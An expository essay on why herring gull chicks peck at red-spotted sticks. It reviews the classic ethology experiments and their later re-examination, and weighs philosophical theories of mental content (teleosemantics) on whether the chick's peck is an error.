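# Cue-bound animal responses: misidentified targets, faithful goals or reflexes

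## The gull chick, the painted stick and three ways to describe the error

Many animals respond to one or two simple features of a thing rather than to the thing as a whole. A herring gull chick, hours after hatching, pecks at the red patch near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up half-digested food for it. The same chick will peck at a red-spotted stick in an experimenter's hand, though the stick provides no food. Biologists have used the case since the 1930s to study instinct. It also raises a philosophical puzzle about what, if anything, the chick gets wrong. Perhaps it mistakes the stick for its parent. Perhaps it was looking for a red thing to peck, and found one. Or the sight of red may trigger the peck as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, and the chick has no goal at all.

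### How a gull chick gets its food

Gull chicks hatch with open eyes and a coat of down, and they can walk, but they depend on both parents for food until some weeks after they learn to fly. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), a doctoral thesis on a close relative of the herring gull, describes feeding as an exchange of signals. The parents take turns to forage. A returning parent may give a long, falling "mew" call, crouch, and stretch its neck towards the ground. The chick peeps and pecks repeatedly at the bill, and the sight and touch of the pecking prompt the parent to regurgitate. The chick then eats from the ground or straight from the bill. Chicks usually get food by pecking, but parents sometimes feed a chick that has not begged.

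Chicks that peck hard seem to benefit. Ruiz-Raya and Velando (2024), in *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, followed chicks from 44 families of yellow-legged gulls on a Spanish island and found that those that begged more intensely at hatching grew faster over their first eight days. This is only a correlation, since a generally vigorous chick might both peck more and grow more. The parents' bill markings look like an adaptation too. Only the large white-headed gulls, about twenty species, have a red spot on a yellow bill. Ferns and Ross-Smith (2009), in *Bill colour in breeding gulls*, suggest that bill patterns evolved to focus the pecks of chicks that hatch small relative to their parents. Red spots occur in the species where this size difference is greatest.

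The *cue* is the perceptible feature that triggers the response, here a red patch on a moving bill. The *target* is what the animal usually reaches by responding and benefits from, here a parent with food. In a gull colony the two nearly always occur together, but an experimenter with a stick can present the cue alone.

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen preferred the term *sign stimulus* for a simple cue that is enough to trigger an innate response. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that innate behaviour is always a response to a few parts of a situation, even when the animal's sense organs detect the rest. For example, an English robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Because different responses depend on different signs, Tinbergen inferred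 that each response has its own mechanism in the nervous system, which he called the innate releasing mechanism.

### Painted heads and a banded rod

In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered newborn chicks two stuffed herring gull heads. One had a bill in its natural colours. On the other, he had painted the bill's red patch yellow to match the rest. Two chicks that he had taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the one without it. Two more, hatched in an incubator, pecked 115 and 32 times. Four chicks is a small sample, but the incubator pair still matters because those chicks had never seen a parent or been fed by one. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

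Tinbergen thought that these tests proved the effect of the patch beyond doubt, but they left open whether only red would do and whether the patch also guides the chick's aim. He proposed trying other colours and moving the patch to the base of the bill. He and his students did so with cardboard models of gull heads. They showed a young chick a model, counted its pecks, then showed it another that differed in one feature, such as the colour of the patch. Tinbergen published the full study with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. In one series the bill was yellow and the patch varied in colour. In another the bill was grey and the patch ranged from white to black. The greater the contrast between patch and bill, whether the patch was lighter or darker, the more the chicks pecked. So contrast draws pecks, as redness does. Collias and Collias took a similar approach to ask whether red plays the same part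 in Franklin's gull, whose whole bill is bright red, and Hailman used a similar set of model heads in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

Tinbergen and Perdeck made a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its tip. It had no head or eyes and was the wrong shape for a gull's bill, but chicks pecked at it faster than at a parent's bill. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, meaning an artificial stimulus that triggers a stronger response than the natural one does.

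Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod might be a fair copy of what a newly hatched chick sees. The chick crouches beneath its parent and sees the bill from below, where the whole bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a thin red streak. Ross-Smith tested this explanation in 2008 by showing each of 31 incubator-hatched chicks, on average about a day old, the banded rod, a card head in profile and a card model of a gull's head from underneath. She found little support for the prediction that the view from underneath would attract chicks as the rod does. She found some evidence for a rival idea, that the rod resembles the soft food parents bring in the first days, such as worms and small fish. Given a choice of foods, chicks went for items that shared the rod's stripes, redness and thinness. However, she could not rule out that the rod attracts chicks only as a by-product of how their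 nervous system works, with no adaptive function.

### What the first data showed about red

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that the chicks in Tinbergen's first experiment pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks usually present the story as a discovery that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen published the finding in a Dutch natural history magazine in 1948. He later blamed his method. His team had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and chicks respond less and less to a harmless object they meet repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Tinbergen compared red and black again, worked out a correction factor, and adjusted the figures, after which red ranked highest.

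Tinbergen's guess about what had gone wrong was reasonable, but he adjusted the figures instead of running an experiment in which the chicks saw every model equally often. His books of 1951 and 1953, which introduced the gull chick to a wide readership, left out the correction. Tinbergen (1955), in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, cited the 1948 article, in which the black patch came out ahead, to support the point that chicks peck at red objects of every kind.

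The discrepancy was discovered because Tinbergen left papers behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Carel ten Cate, a Leiden biologist, later acquired the old data sheets and models, which his former student Machteld recalls came to him in a set of office drawers. He compared the data with each published account and found that the descriptions of when and how Tinbergen did the experiment, and of its results, had departed further from the data over the years. In a news report reproduced in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he said that "a lot of small steps make a big one". He suggested expectancy bias, the influence of the result a researcher expects, as a possible cause. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) also includes his observation that undergraduates did most of the work, and raises the question of whether it is fair to judge a study of that age by later standards.

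Some of ten Cate's students suggested repeating the work, so he and his colleagues built replicas of the models and ran two experiments. In the first they copied the original schedule, showing the red-patched head more often than the others, and red again failed to come first. In the second they showed every model equally often, and red moved to the top while the others kept the same order relative to one another. The chicks' interest in the red model also fell off disproportionately under the original schedule, as Tinbergen had suspected. He was right about the chicks, but the accounts that made him famous for it described an experiment he never ran.

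Popular accounts often claim more than this evidence supports. The Swedish Museum of Natural History's *The herring gull* correctly says that a stick with a red spot is enough to set off the pecking. A Macmillan textbook passage, *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, also calls the red dot "necessary". But Goethe's chicks pecked 58 times at a bill with no red on it, and the chicks in the first Leiden experiment preferred black. Red is a strong cue for a naive chick, and it works alongside contrast, shape and movement.

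### Three readings of the peck

Suppose a newly hatched chick sees the stick and pecks it. The dispute is over how to describe what caused the peck, not over the movement itself.

On the *target reading*, the chick has a goal beyond the cue, such as getting food from its parent. It finds the parent's bill using a detector, some state of its visual system that red patches and thin moving shapes switch on. The stick also switches the detector on, so the chick applies a sensible goal to the wrong object, as a person might wave to a stranger in a coat like a friend's. Tinbergen himself slipped into this way of talking when he described male sticklebacks that his team had overfed until their bellies swelled like those of females carrying eggs. He wrote that courting males "mistook them for females".

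Anyone who holds the target reading has to say what the chick mistakes the stick for. Conover and Miller, whose 1981 study Ross-Smith describes, noticed that chicks pecked hard at both rods and models that resembled real heads, but peeped at the models and stayed nearly silent in front of the rods. They concluded that the chicks took the rods for food and not for a parent's bill. If so, the chick still misidentifies the stick, but it takes it for a worm and pecks in order to eat it. Pecking at a bill and pecking at a rod may then be different behaviours.

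On the *cue reading*, the chick's goal is the cue itself, something red, thin and moving to peck at. The stick fits that description, so the chick's detector is accurate and the chick succeeds. The banded rod needs no special explanation, because it fits the goal better than the parent's bill does. The chick still gets no food, and one that spent its days pecking at sticks would starve, but that is a drawback of having this goal. Natural selection could favour the goal because, in a gull colony, the red thing in front of a chick is nearly always a bill.

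On the *reflex reading*, the cue triggers the peck and no goal is involved. Some detector switches on and the head goes forward. The chick does not peck in order to get food or to touch red. Its peck at the stick wastes effort and can count as a failure relative to pecking's biological function, but on this reading the chick has no standard of its own that the peck could fail to meet.

| Reading | The chick's detector, faced with the stick | The chick's goal | Is pecking the stick an error? |
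|---|---|---|---|
| Target reading | Wrongly identifies the stick as the target | The target: food from a parent, or food | Yes. The chick misidentifies the stick and misses its goal |
| Cue reading | Correctly registers the cue | The cue: pecking a red, thin, moving thing | No. The chick achieves its goal, though the peck earns no food |
| Reflex reading | Switches on, as it does for a bill | None | Not in pursuing a goal. The peck only fails to do its biological job |

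The peck counts fit every row of the table. They measure how strongly different objects trigger the response, and a chick that mistakes sticks for bills, one that likes sticks and one with a stick-sensitive reflex could all produce the same counts. Habituation doesn't settle the question either. The chick may have pecked less at the red model because it was learning that this object does not feed it, but simple reflexes also weaken when a harmless stimulus is repeated.

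### Representation, content and purpose

People who argue about the chick often confuse three questions: whether any state inside it represents anything; if so, whether that state represents a parent, food or just a red shape; and whether the chick pecks for the sake of some outcome. Pecking a dummy does not by itself show that the chick has made a mistake. If it has made one, it did not necessarily take the dummy for its parent, and even if it did, it did not necessarily want to be fed.

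A smoke alarm can give a false alarm without having a goal. When burnt toast sets one off, one person may call it a correct detection of smoke and another a false alarm about a fire. They disagree about what the signal represents, but neither thinks the alarm is trying to save the house. Similarly, a chick's detector might wrongly represent the stick as a parent while the peck follows as a plain reflex. This description combines the detector from the target reading with the absence of a goal from the reflex reading. The table has no row for it because the reflex reading leaves open whether the detector represents anything.

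Conversely, showing that a chick pecks for the sake of an outcome would not settle the choice between the target reading and the cue reading, because the outcome might be a meal or contact with the red thing.

Each question calls for different evidence. To find out whether an animal acts for an outcome, experimenters can make the outcome less attractive and see whether the behaviour declines, a method called outcome devaluation. What a state represents is harder to settle, and some of the dispute is philosophical. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do, so part of the answer lies in the history of the species and not in how the chick responds to the stick. As for whether the state represents anything at all, the usual question is whether describing it as accurate or mistaken explains something about the behaviour that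 a list of triggers and responses would miss.

The reflex reading could be true of a hatchling and the target reading true of the same bird a week later. Hailman (1969) concluded in *How an Instinct is Learned* that the gull chick's instinct is not fully developed at birth and depends heavily on experience to develop normally. Ross-Smith likewise found that naive chicks peck at a wide range of things and adjust quickly with experience. At its first peck, an incubator-hatched chick has never eaten, so if it is already after food from a parent, it must have hatched with that goal. A week-old chick has had many meals from a red-spotted bill, so it could have learned the goal.

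## A goal beyond the cue, misapplied by the detector

Many people who watch a gull chick peck at a stick adopt the target reading without noticing, because they describe their own slips the same way. Defending that reading requires four claims.

1. Natural selection favoured pecking at red, thin, moving things because chicks that did so in past generations got food.
2. The state in the chick's visual system that sets off the peck represents whatever had to be true for such pecks to pay off.
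3. What had to be true was that a parent with food was there. The state therefore means something like "parent with food here", and a stick makes it false.
4. The chick pecks in order to get the food.

The claim about the chick's purpose needs separate support, since a mistaken detector could also drive a reflex. Philosophers have mostly argued over how to derive a meaning from a history of successful pecks. That history is also open to doubt, since field experiments suggest that pecking may not be what makes a parent feed its chick.

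### Functions and the possibility of error

A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, while the thumping did nothing to keep their owners alive. A trait's *selected-effect function* is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. In the philosopher Karen Neander's stricter definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an item's function is whatever items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes behind it.

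A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its ancestry, not on what it can do now. Functions can also be lost. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs were for flying, but their flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function.

Teleosemantics uses this standard to explain how a state inside an animal can be wrong. If a state represented whatever causes it, nobody could ever misperceive anything. When someone mistook a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat, their state would represent "cat or newspaper", and the newspaper would make it true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content, and Jerry Fodor made it famous. Gull chicks, for example, have pecked at sticks, cherries and shoe soles. If causes alone fixed content, a chick's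 detector would represent "bill or stick or cherry or shoe sole" and would be right every time. A function allows for error because a state can have the job of marking one kind of thing even if other things also trigger it.

### Senders, receivers and the condition for success

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the founding versions of teleosemantics in 1984. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail at a sign of danger, and nearby beavers dive. The slapping beaver is the sender, or producer, of the signal, and the diving beavers are its receivers, or consumers. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger to escape, so the slap means danger. It can mean this even if many slaps are false alarms, as long as the danger was real often enough for diving to benefit beavers overall.

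The same arrangement can hold inside one animal, where a sensory mechanism produces a state and a mechanism that controls movement uses it. To find out what the state represents, Millikan looks at the past occasions when the movement mechanism did what it was selected for doing, and asks what the state had to correspond to in the world for that to happen. She calls this the *Normal condition*, capitalised because it concerns the occasions that explain selection, however rare they were. She leaves out things like oxygen and gravity, which frogs and beavers have also always needed, because they do not explain why using the state brought success.

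A gull family contains both arrangements. The patch on the bill is a signal from parent to chick, and responding to it benefits the chick only if the bird that wears it is going to feed the chick. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill*, found that chicks beg with different intensity at dummy heads whose spots differ no more than real parents' spots do. Inside the chick, the visual system produces a state that the pecking mechanism uses. On Millikan's account, the patch and the inner state both have a content that involves a parent and food, and an experimenter's painted stick is a forged signal.

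Papineau starts with desires. Selection favoured the ability to form a desire because the desire had a particular effect, and the desire is for that effect. The content of a belief follows from the desire it works with. If someone who wants food walks to the fridge, the walk will satisfy the desire only if the fridge contains food, so the person believes that it does. Likewise, if a chick wants food, the state that steers it towards a red patch is true when pecking there would bring food, and false when the patch is on a stick.

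Papineau thus reaches the same verdict as Millikan, but only for a chick that already has a desire for food. His account explains what a desire is about, but it cannot show that a hatchling has one. It also ties the object of a desire closely to what helps reproduction, and critics object that the two can differ. A person may want sex without wanting children, although selection favoured the desire because it led to children. Similarly, a chick might want a red thing to peck, although selection favoured that desire because it led to food.

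### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have tested these theories mainly with the example of a frog. It flicks its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving, which around a pond is usually an insect. It also snaps at a pellet tossed past it. In a classic 1959 study of frog vision, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the frog as having bug detectors that small moving objects easily fool.

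Millikan's method supports that description. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when something nourishing was there, so the frog's state is false when it responds to a pellet. But she first gave the state's content as "an edible bug" and later as "frog food", which do not apply to all the same things. The cue itself is a third candidate for the content.

| If the frog's state means | A pellet makes it | A dangled scrap of meat makes it | A fly with a deadly infection makes it |
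|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | False | False | True |
| Frog food | False | True | False |
| Small dark moving thing | True | True | True |

The frog snaps at all three objects, so its snapping is not evidence for one row over another. This is the *indeterminacy problem*. Fodor argued that the history of selection is not evidence for one either. Around a pond, flies, frog food and small dark moving things are very nearly the same objects, so a frog that caught more of one also caught more of the others. It left the same number of descendants however a biologist describes its diet.

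The darkness and movement of flies made the frog's tongue go out, and their nutrients then fed the frog. Both contributed to every successful meal, at different stages, so it isn't enough to reply that selection responds to causes and that flies helped frogs because they were nourishing. Anyone who picks one of these properties as the content has to say why its stage matters. Millikan picks the stage at which the user of the state benefits. Neander picks the stage at which the detector responds, which favours the cue reading.

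Fred Dretske, another founder of the field, found the same problem in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen and contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them draws them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. Dretske concluded that the case is ambiguous, since the bacteria could be mistaken about where the oxygen is or the magnets could be correctly tracking the local magnetic field. He proposed that a state is definitely about the distant thing only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of cues could serve as the content instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies. Dretske later dropped the condition as a general requirement, partly because it would deny content to innate perception.

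His proposal still brings out a difference between a hatchling and an older chick. A naive hatchling responds to a small set of visual triggers. According to the studies Ross-Smith reviews, chicks soon come to recognise their parents by voice and appearance, and learn the features of their nest site. A chick that can find its parent by call, appearance or nest site is harder to describe as tracking one particular cue.

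Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* is about whether chimpanzees understand what others see, but its argument applies to any detector. People recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure, so a horse in a good cow costume, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, would fool them. Their idea of a cow goes along more reliably with these signs than with actual cows. If responding to signs meant representing only signs, nobody would ever think about cows. The fact that a red rod fools a chick therefore doesn't show whether the chick represents parents or only redness and thinness. Any theory still has to explain how a state comes to be about more than the evidence for it.

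### A creature that likes red

Paul Pietroski invented an animal for which Millikan's answer seems plainly wrong. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy it, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red at the top, such as the sunrise or some flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

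Climbing in response to the state helped ancestral kimu only when the hilltop was free of snorf. On Millikan's theory, then, the state means "no snorf this way", and no kimu represents red. Pietroski finds this absurd. A living kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Nourishment is invisible, so if only visible causes could be represented, a tortoise could never have a state that means "food this way". Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill every day than a fondness for red flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics can answer that wanting to see the sunrise is reason enough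 to climb a hill, and that it is not clear that describing an animal's states is meant to make its behaviour look sensible.

The red flag is less decisive than it seems because, as with the stick, a kimu would walk up to it whether it wrongly took the place to be safe or simply wanted red. The stronger evidence is that kimu ignore a snorf when nothing red is in view, and snorf make no difference to anything else they do.

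The kimu benefit from the absence of a predator, which they never perceive, whereas a gull chick benefits from food, which reaches its mouth and can change what it does next time. It is therefore less far-fetched to attribute a content about food to the chick than "no snorf this way" to a kimu, at least once the chick has eaten.

### Hungry leopards and protein-rich insects

In the forthcoming paper *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington argues that real animal signals raise the same difficulties. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for leopards and similar carnivores, another for eagles and a third for snakes, and monkeys that hear the calls respond differently to each. Millikan takes the leopard call to mean that a leopard is near. But climbing a tree helped past vervets only if the leopard was hunting, and a leopard that has just eaten is no danger unless it has cubs to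 feed. Withrington argues that, by Millikan's own method, the call should mean something like "carnivore that is hungry or has cubs to feed", a condition that vervets cannot detect.

Common marmosets give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. A marmoset that hears a recording of the call searches for insects where it has found them before. The main benefit of insects is protein, so by Millikan's method the call would be about protein. Spix's disc-winged bats, which roost in rolled-up leaves, call from inside a suitable leaf to guide their companions to it. The leaf protects them from predators, but researchers who study the bats say that the call conveys where the roost is. Withrington treats the bats as a real-life counterpart of the kimu.

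Neander had raised a similar objection about male hoverflies, which chase females on sight. Only matings with fertile females that lived long enough to breed explain why the male's detector evolved, so on Millikan's method it should represent "fertile females that will not be eaten soon". Millikan replied that the detector is not sensitive to signs of fertility. Withrington answers that by "sensitive" Millikan means only "correlated", and that the detector's response was correlated with fertility on the occasions that explain why it was selected.

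He proposes to settle such disputes by looking at how ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, explain what animals do. Researchers who work on frogs and toads say that the animal recognises prey by its small size and movement, and that this ability evolved because it provides nourishment. Withrington adds to Millikan's requirement that a signal must represent something that normally causes the animal to produce it. This rules out protein and the leopard's hunger, leaving insects and leopards as what the signals represent.

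Applied to a gull chick, the requirement would remove the food from "parent with food here". The chick cannot see the food in its parent's stomach, so that food cannot cause it to peck, but the parent can, through its bill. That leaves "parent here", which is still false when the chick pecks at a stick. When a parent returns without food, "parent with food here" is false but "parent here" is true. Withrington's requirement does not stop the content from being reduced to the cue, though, because a red patch also causes pecking. Keeping the parent in the content depends on Millikan's part of the theory, and on the ethologists' word "recognise" meaning more than "respond to". In any case, ethologists disagree about whether the peck is begging from a parent or an attempt to eat.

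### Whether pecking gets a chick fed

The first claim in the argument, that chicks got food by pecking, seems the safest. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman summarised earlier field reports of chicks that peck at the parent's bill, take half-digested food from it, and rarely peck when no parent is present. Biologists often call the pecking "food-begging", which implies that it makes the parent provide food.

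Miller and Conover (1979), in *Differential Effects of Chick Vocalizations and Bill-Pecking on Parental Behavior*, tested this in ring-billed gull colonies in Washington State. They placed a single hatchling in each nest. To stop some of the chicks pecking at the bill, they covered those chicks' eyes with canvas discs painted to look like a chick's eye and head spots. Over the next day and a half, they saw parents offer food at 24 of 27 nests with blindfolded chicks and at 23 of 25 nests with sighted chicks. The parents turned to present the food to the blindfolded chick's head, although the chick neither pecked nor reached for the bill.

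Miller and Conover surgically silenced other chicks, which could still see. These chicks pecked as vigorously as any, but their parents hardly fed them. On the first day, parents fed them on average once in 36 hours of observation, against once in about four hours for normal chicks. By the end of the third day, only two of 29 silenced chicks were known to be alive, compared with 45 of 54 normal ones. Chicks that had a similar operation but kept their voices received food about as often as normal chicks, so the surgery itself was not to blame. When the experimenters put normal chicks into 11 nests where silenced ones had died, parents at all 11 fed them within eight hours. Silencing chicks that had already spent three days with their parents made little difference.

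Miller and Conover concluded that pecking is neither necessary nor sufficient to start parents feeding, and they warned against the label "food-begging". They suggested that pecking instead helps the chick find its source of food and learn what it looks like. Counts from glaucous-winged gulls seem to suggest that pecking does encourage feeding, with about 18 pecks before a successful feeding and about six before an unsuccessful attempt. But hungry chicks also call more, so the counts cannot separate the effect of pecking from that of calling.

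The experiment has limits. The ring-billed gull has a dark ring on its bill where the herring gull has a red spot, so chicks of the two species may respond differently. A chick alone in a nest has no siblings to compete with. Miller and Conover also counted offers of food, which a chick still has to take.

Their result changes the account of what the peck is for, though the peck is still connected to food. If pecking makes a parent regurgitate, it is useful when a parent with food is there to prompt. If pecking is how the chick finds and seizes food, it is useful when there is food in front of the chick, and the parent matters only as the place where food usually turns up. A stick is the wrong object in both cases, but in the second the chick's state would mean "food here", without referring to a parent.

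### Parent, bill or worm

In Ross-Smith's experiments with lesser black-backed gull chicks, the white stripes on the banded rod did the most to attract pecks, followed by its red colour. She then offered chicks a striped or segmented food beside a plain one, such as an earthworm beside a plain item or striped pasta beside plain pasta. Chicks pecked first at the striped or segmented food in 119 of 180 trials. The small fish and worms that many gulls bring to new hatchlings have scales or segments.

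In another test, 64 chicks each faced six pieces of earthworm, six thin strips of chicken and six discs of chicken about the size of the spot on a parent's bill. The chicks aimed 42 per cent of their pecks at the discs and 34 per cent at the worms, but they ate 71 per cent of the worms they pecked and only 39 per cent of the discs. The 19 chicks that ate the most pecked mainly at worms. Ross-Smith suggests that hungry chicks look for worms, while chicks with less appetite peck at things that resemble the spot.

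Experience also affects chicks' responses to the two kinds of dummy differently. Among chicks taken from nests, the heavier ones were probably older and had probably eaten before. They pecked less than lighter chicks at flat model heads, but not at the rod. If chicks took the rod for a parent's head, it should have lost its appeal as they learned what their parents look like. Ross-Smith thinks that separate mechanisms may control the two responses, and that chicks may switch between a "begging mode" and a "feeding mode".

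Her other tests did not settle whether the rod attracts chicks by resembling food. Only 16 of 34 incubator-hatched chicks would eat spaghetti in tomato sauce, which is thin and reddish, while 32 ate tinned macaroni and 32 ate pasta hoops. Objects fixed to the tip of a model bill, as if the parent were holding food, drew pecks away from the red spot but did not raise the total number of pecks. She did not treat this as evidence against the food idea, because the objects looked little like the rod or the food that parents regurgitate. The chicks in the worm test came from nests, so some may already have eaten worms, although she thought this unlikely because they looked newly hatched. Ross-Smith concluded that chicks have innate food preferences, but that she could not substantiate a link between these and the chicks' attraction to the rod.

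A defender of the target reading may therefore need two targets, a parent for the painted head and a worm for the banded rod.

### Representing food and wanting it

Even if the philosophical and biological problems were solved and the chick's detector did represent food, this would not show that the chick wants food. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state gets its content partly from the digestive system, which uses the state in the sense that it does its job only when the state occurs in the presence of something nourishing. If a digestive system, which has no wants, can help give a state its meaning, then the fact that the state means "food" is no evidence that the animal is seeking food.

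Millikan holds that the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct a response. But a state that describes food and directs a peck need not involve a desire to eat, because the chick can carry out the instruction "peck that" whether or not it cares what follows. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that in cases this simple, calling the state a representation adds nothing to the biological explanation.

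The effect of hunger is the most promising evidence of a goal in these experiments. If Ross-Smith is right that hungry chicks turn to worms, then a chick's need for food affects what it pecks at, as we would expect if it pecks to be fed. But hunger might just make the worm detector easier to trigger, without the chick expecting a meal. It is equally hard to interpret the silenced ring-billed chicks, which kept pecking hard at parents that hardly ever fed them. They might have been desperate for food, or they might peck whenever they see a bill.

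## The cue itself as the goal

If the silenced ring-billed chicks were pecking to eat, they should have lost interest after a while. On the cue reading, a chick simply likes pecking at bills, so it gets what it wants and has no reason to stop, and a painted stick might suit it as well as a parent would.

The cue reading makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the chick's visual system represents a red, thin, moving thing, with no reference to parents or food, so the representation is accurate even when that thing is a stick. The second is that the chick wants to peck at such a thing for its own sake. The first could be true without the second if the chick saw the red patch accurately but pecked it because it wanted to be fed. The error would then lie in whatever leads the chick to expect food from red patches.

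Pietroski stipulated that his imaginary kimu see red and enjoy it. For a real animal, each claim needs its own evidence, and philosophers have worked mainly on the first.

### What a toad's brain cells respond to

Karen Neander gives the fullest defence of the claim about perception, and her main example is a toad. Neander (2015) explains in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* that toads hunt things of a certain size that are longer than they are wide and move along their long axis, as a crawling worm does. They hunt crickets and millipedes, and large toads also hunt mice. They do not hunt a stunned worm that an experimenter strings up and moves sideways, although it is just as good to eat.

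Biologists have traced this preference into the brain. Cells that carry signals from the eye respond to moving things, but their responses don't match the toad's behaviour. The responses of T5-2 cells, further along in the midbrain, do match it, and when these cells fire, the toad turns towards its prey. They also fire when a cardboard rectangle moves past lengthwise, and the toad treats the cardboard as prey. Neander notes that the firing misrepresents the cardboard if it means "food" but represents it correctly if it means "worm-like". The chick's response to the stick can be read in the same two ways.

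Neander chooses "worm-like" because she thinks it is the content that explains how the toad sees. In *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, Mendelovici and Bourget identify two principles behind the choice. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and visual content must be something the brain can extract from retinal signals. Nourishment meets neither condition. Light from a worm carries information about its shape and movement, but the toad's cells fire no differently if the worm has no food value. Similarly, light from a gull's bill carries information to the chick's eye about the bill's redness and thinness, but not about the fish in the parent's stomach. Neander allows that people may talk of "food" for other purposes, such as explaining the toad's behavior in everyday terms.

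Neander's theory turns this into a rule. As Martinez describes it in his review of *A Mark of the Mental*, a sensory state means "there's C" if and only if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to C, and does so because of the features that make something C. Such a function is defined partly by what causes the response. Many animals, for example, produce melatonin, a hormone that makes them sleepy, when the light dims. Selection favoured producing it then over producing it in bright light or at random, so the gland that makes it has the function of responding to dimming. Neander therefore starts from the mechanism that produces a state, whereas Millikan starts from the one that uses it.

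The rule alone doesn't settle whether the chick's state represents a red patch or the light it reflects, because the patch affects the chick only through that light, and the chick's visual system has the function of responding to both. Neander adds a *distality condition* to choose between them. Selection favoured responding to the light because that was a way of responding to red things, and not the other way round, so the state represents the red thing. In *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, de Sá Pereira (2023) describes her as accepting the stimulation at the sense organ as the content, but the distality condition is meant to avoid that result. The condition doesn't make the parent the content either, because it only ranks candidates that pass the main rule. "Parent" fails that rule because the chick's visual system responds in the same way to a suitable stick.

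Martinez doubts that this last step is secure. What counts as a cause often depends on the context of the question. Lettvin and his colleagues wrote of a system for detecting bugs, and it seems fair to say that a frog responds to bugs by responding to how they look. By the same logic, a chick responds to its parent by responding to the patch on the parent's bill, so "parent" passes the main rule. Neander could reply that only what the cells can tell apart counts, which rules out the parent. But signals lose information as they travel, so the cells must carry at least as much information about the light reaching the eye as about the object that reflected it. This stricter test may therefore rule out the red patch too.

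Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks that Neander has won the argument with other teleosemanticists about what the toad's state represents, but that selection plays no part in the explanation. To explain how a toad picks out prey, a biologist has to find the relevant cells and specify what makes them fire, and can add the history that produced the cells later or leave it out.

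Burge's complaint that calling such states representations adds nothing to the biology is especially awkward here. If the state means only what normally sets it off, saying that it "represents" red, thin things seems to be another way of saying that it responds to them. De Sá Pereira explains that Burge reserves the word for perception with constancy, the ability to track one feature of the world while the stimulation changes, as a tiger does when it judges a deer's size at different distances. Neander has to answer that her states can be wrong, whereas a mere response cannot.

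### Whether a healthy chick can be wrong

Neander's theory seems at first to leave little room for error. If a state means whatever its detector has the function of responding to, a detector in working order will usually be right. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories that base content on an animal's past face a persistent tension between giving a state one definite content and allowing it to misrepresent. Neander gives the state a definite content, which leaves few possible errors.

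Neander replies by pointing to malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Damage can also make a toad's T5-2 cells fire at a stunned cricket moving sideways. Neither a hand nor a sideways cricket fits the content, so on Neander's account the state is false. The cricket case also shows how far her verdicts depart from Millikan's, since she counts the toad as in error even though the cricket is a good meal.

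The reply shows that the theory allows mistakes, but not that the gull chick's peck is one of them. The chick is healthy, the light is ordinary, and the stick is red, thin and moving. On Neander's account the chick sees the stick as it is, which she would accept.

The theory also permits errors that don't come from damage. People with normal eyesight can see red where there is none because of a contrasting background or strange lighting. An experimenter could test this on a chick by holding a white stick under a red lamp. If the chick's detector switched on, it would represent something red, and the representation would be false. The chick would presumably peck at the white stick much as it pecks at a red one, so an observer who only counted pecks could not tell the true state from the false one.

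Mendelovici and Bourget raise the possibility, which the theory rules out, that a system in perfect working order might represent one thing even though something else reliably causes its states. Their example is human colour vision, which responds to the way surfaces reflect light but arguably presents colours as simple properties, quite unlike any reflective property. Someone who thinks a red stick really does look like a parent to the chick is proposing a similar case. Neander would probably deny that such cases can occur, and her two principles support her if the aim is to explain how a visual system processes signals. The reviewers worry that her book begins with a different aim, to explain how thoughts and experiences come to be about things at all.

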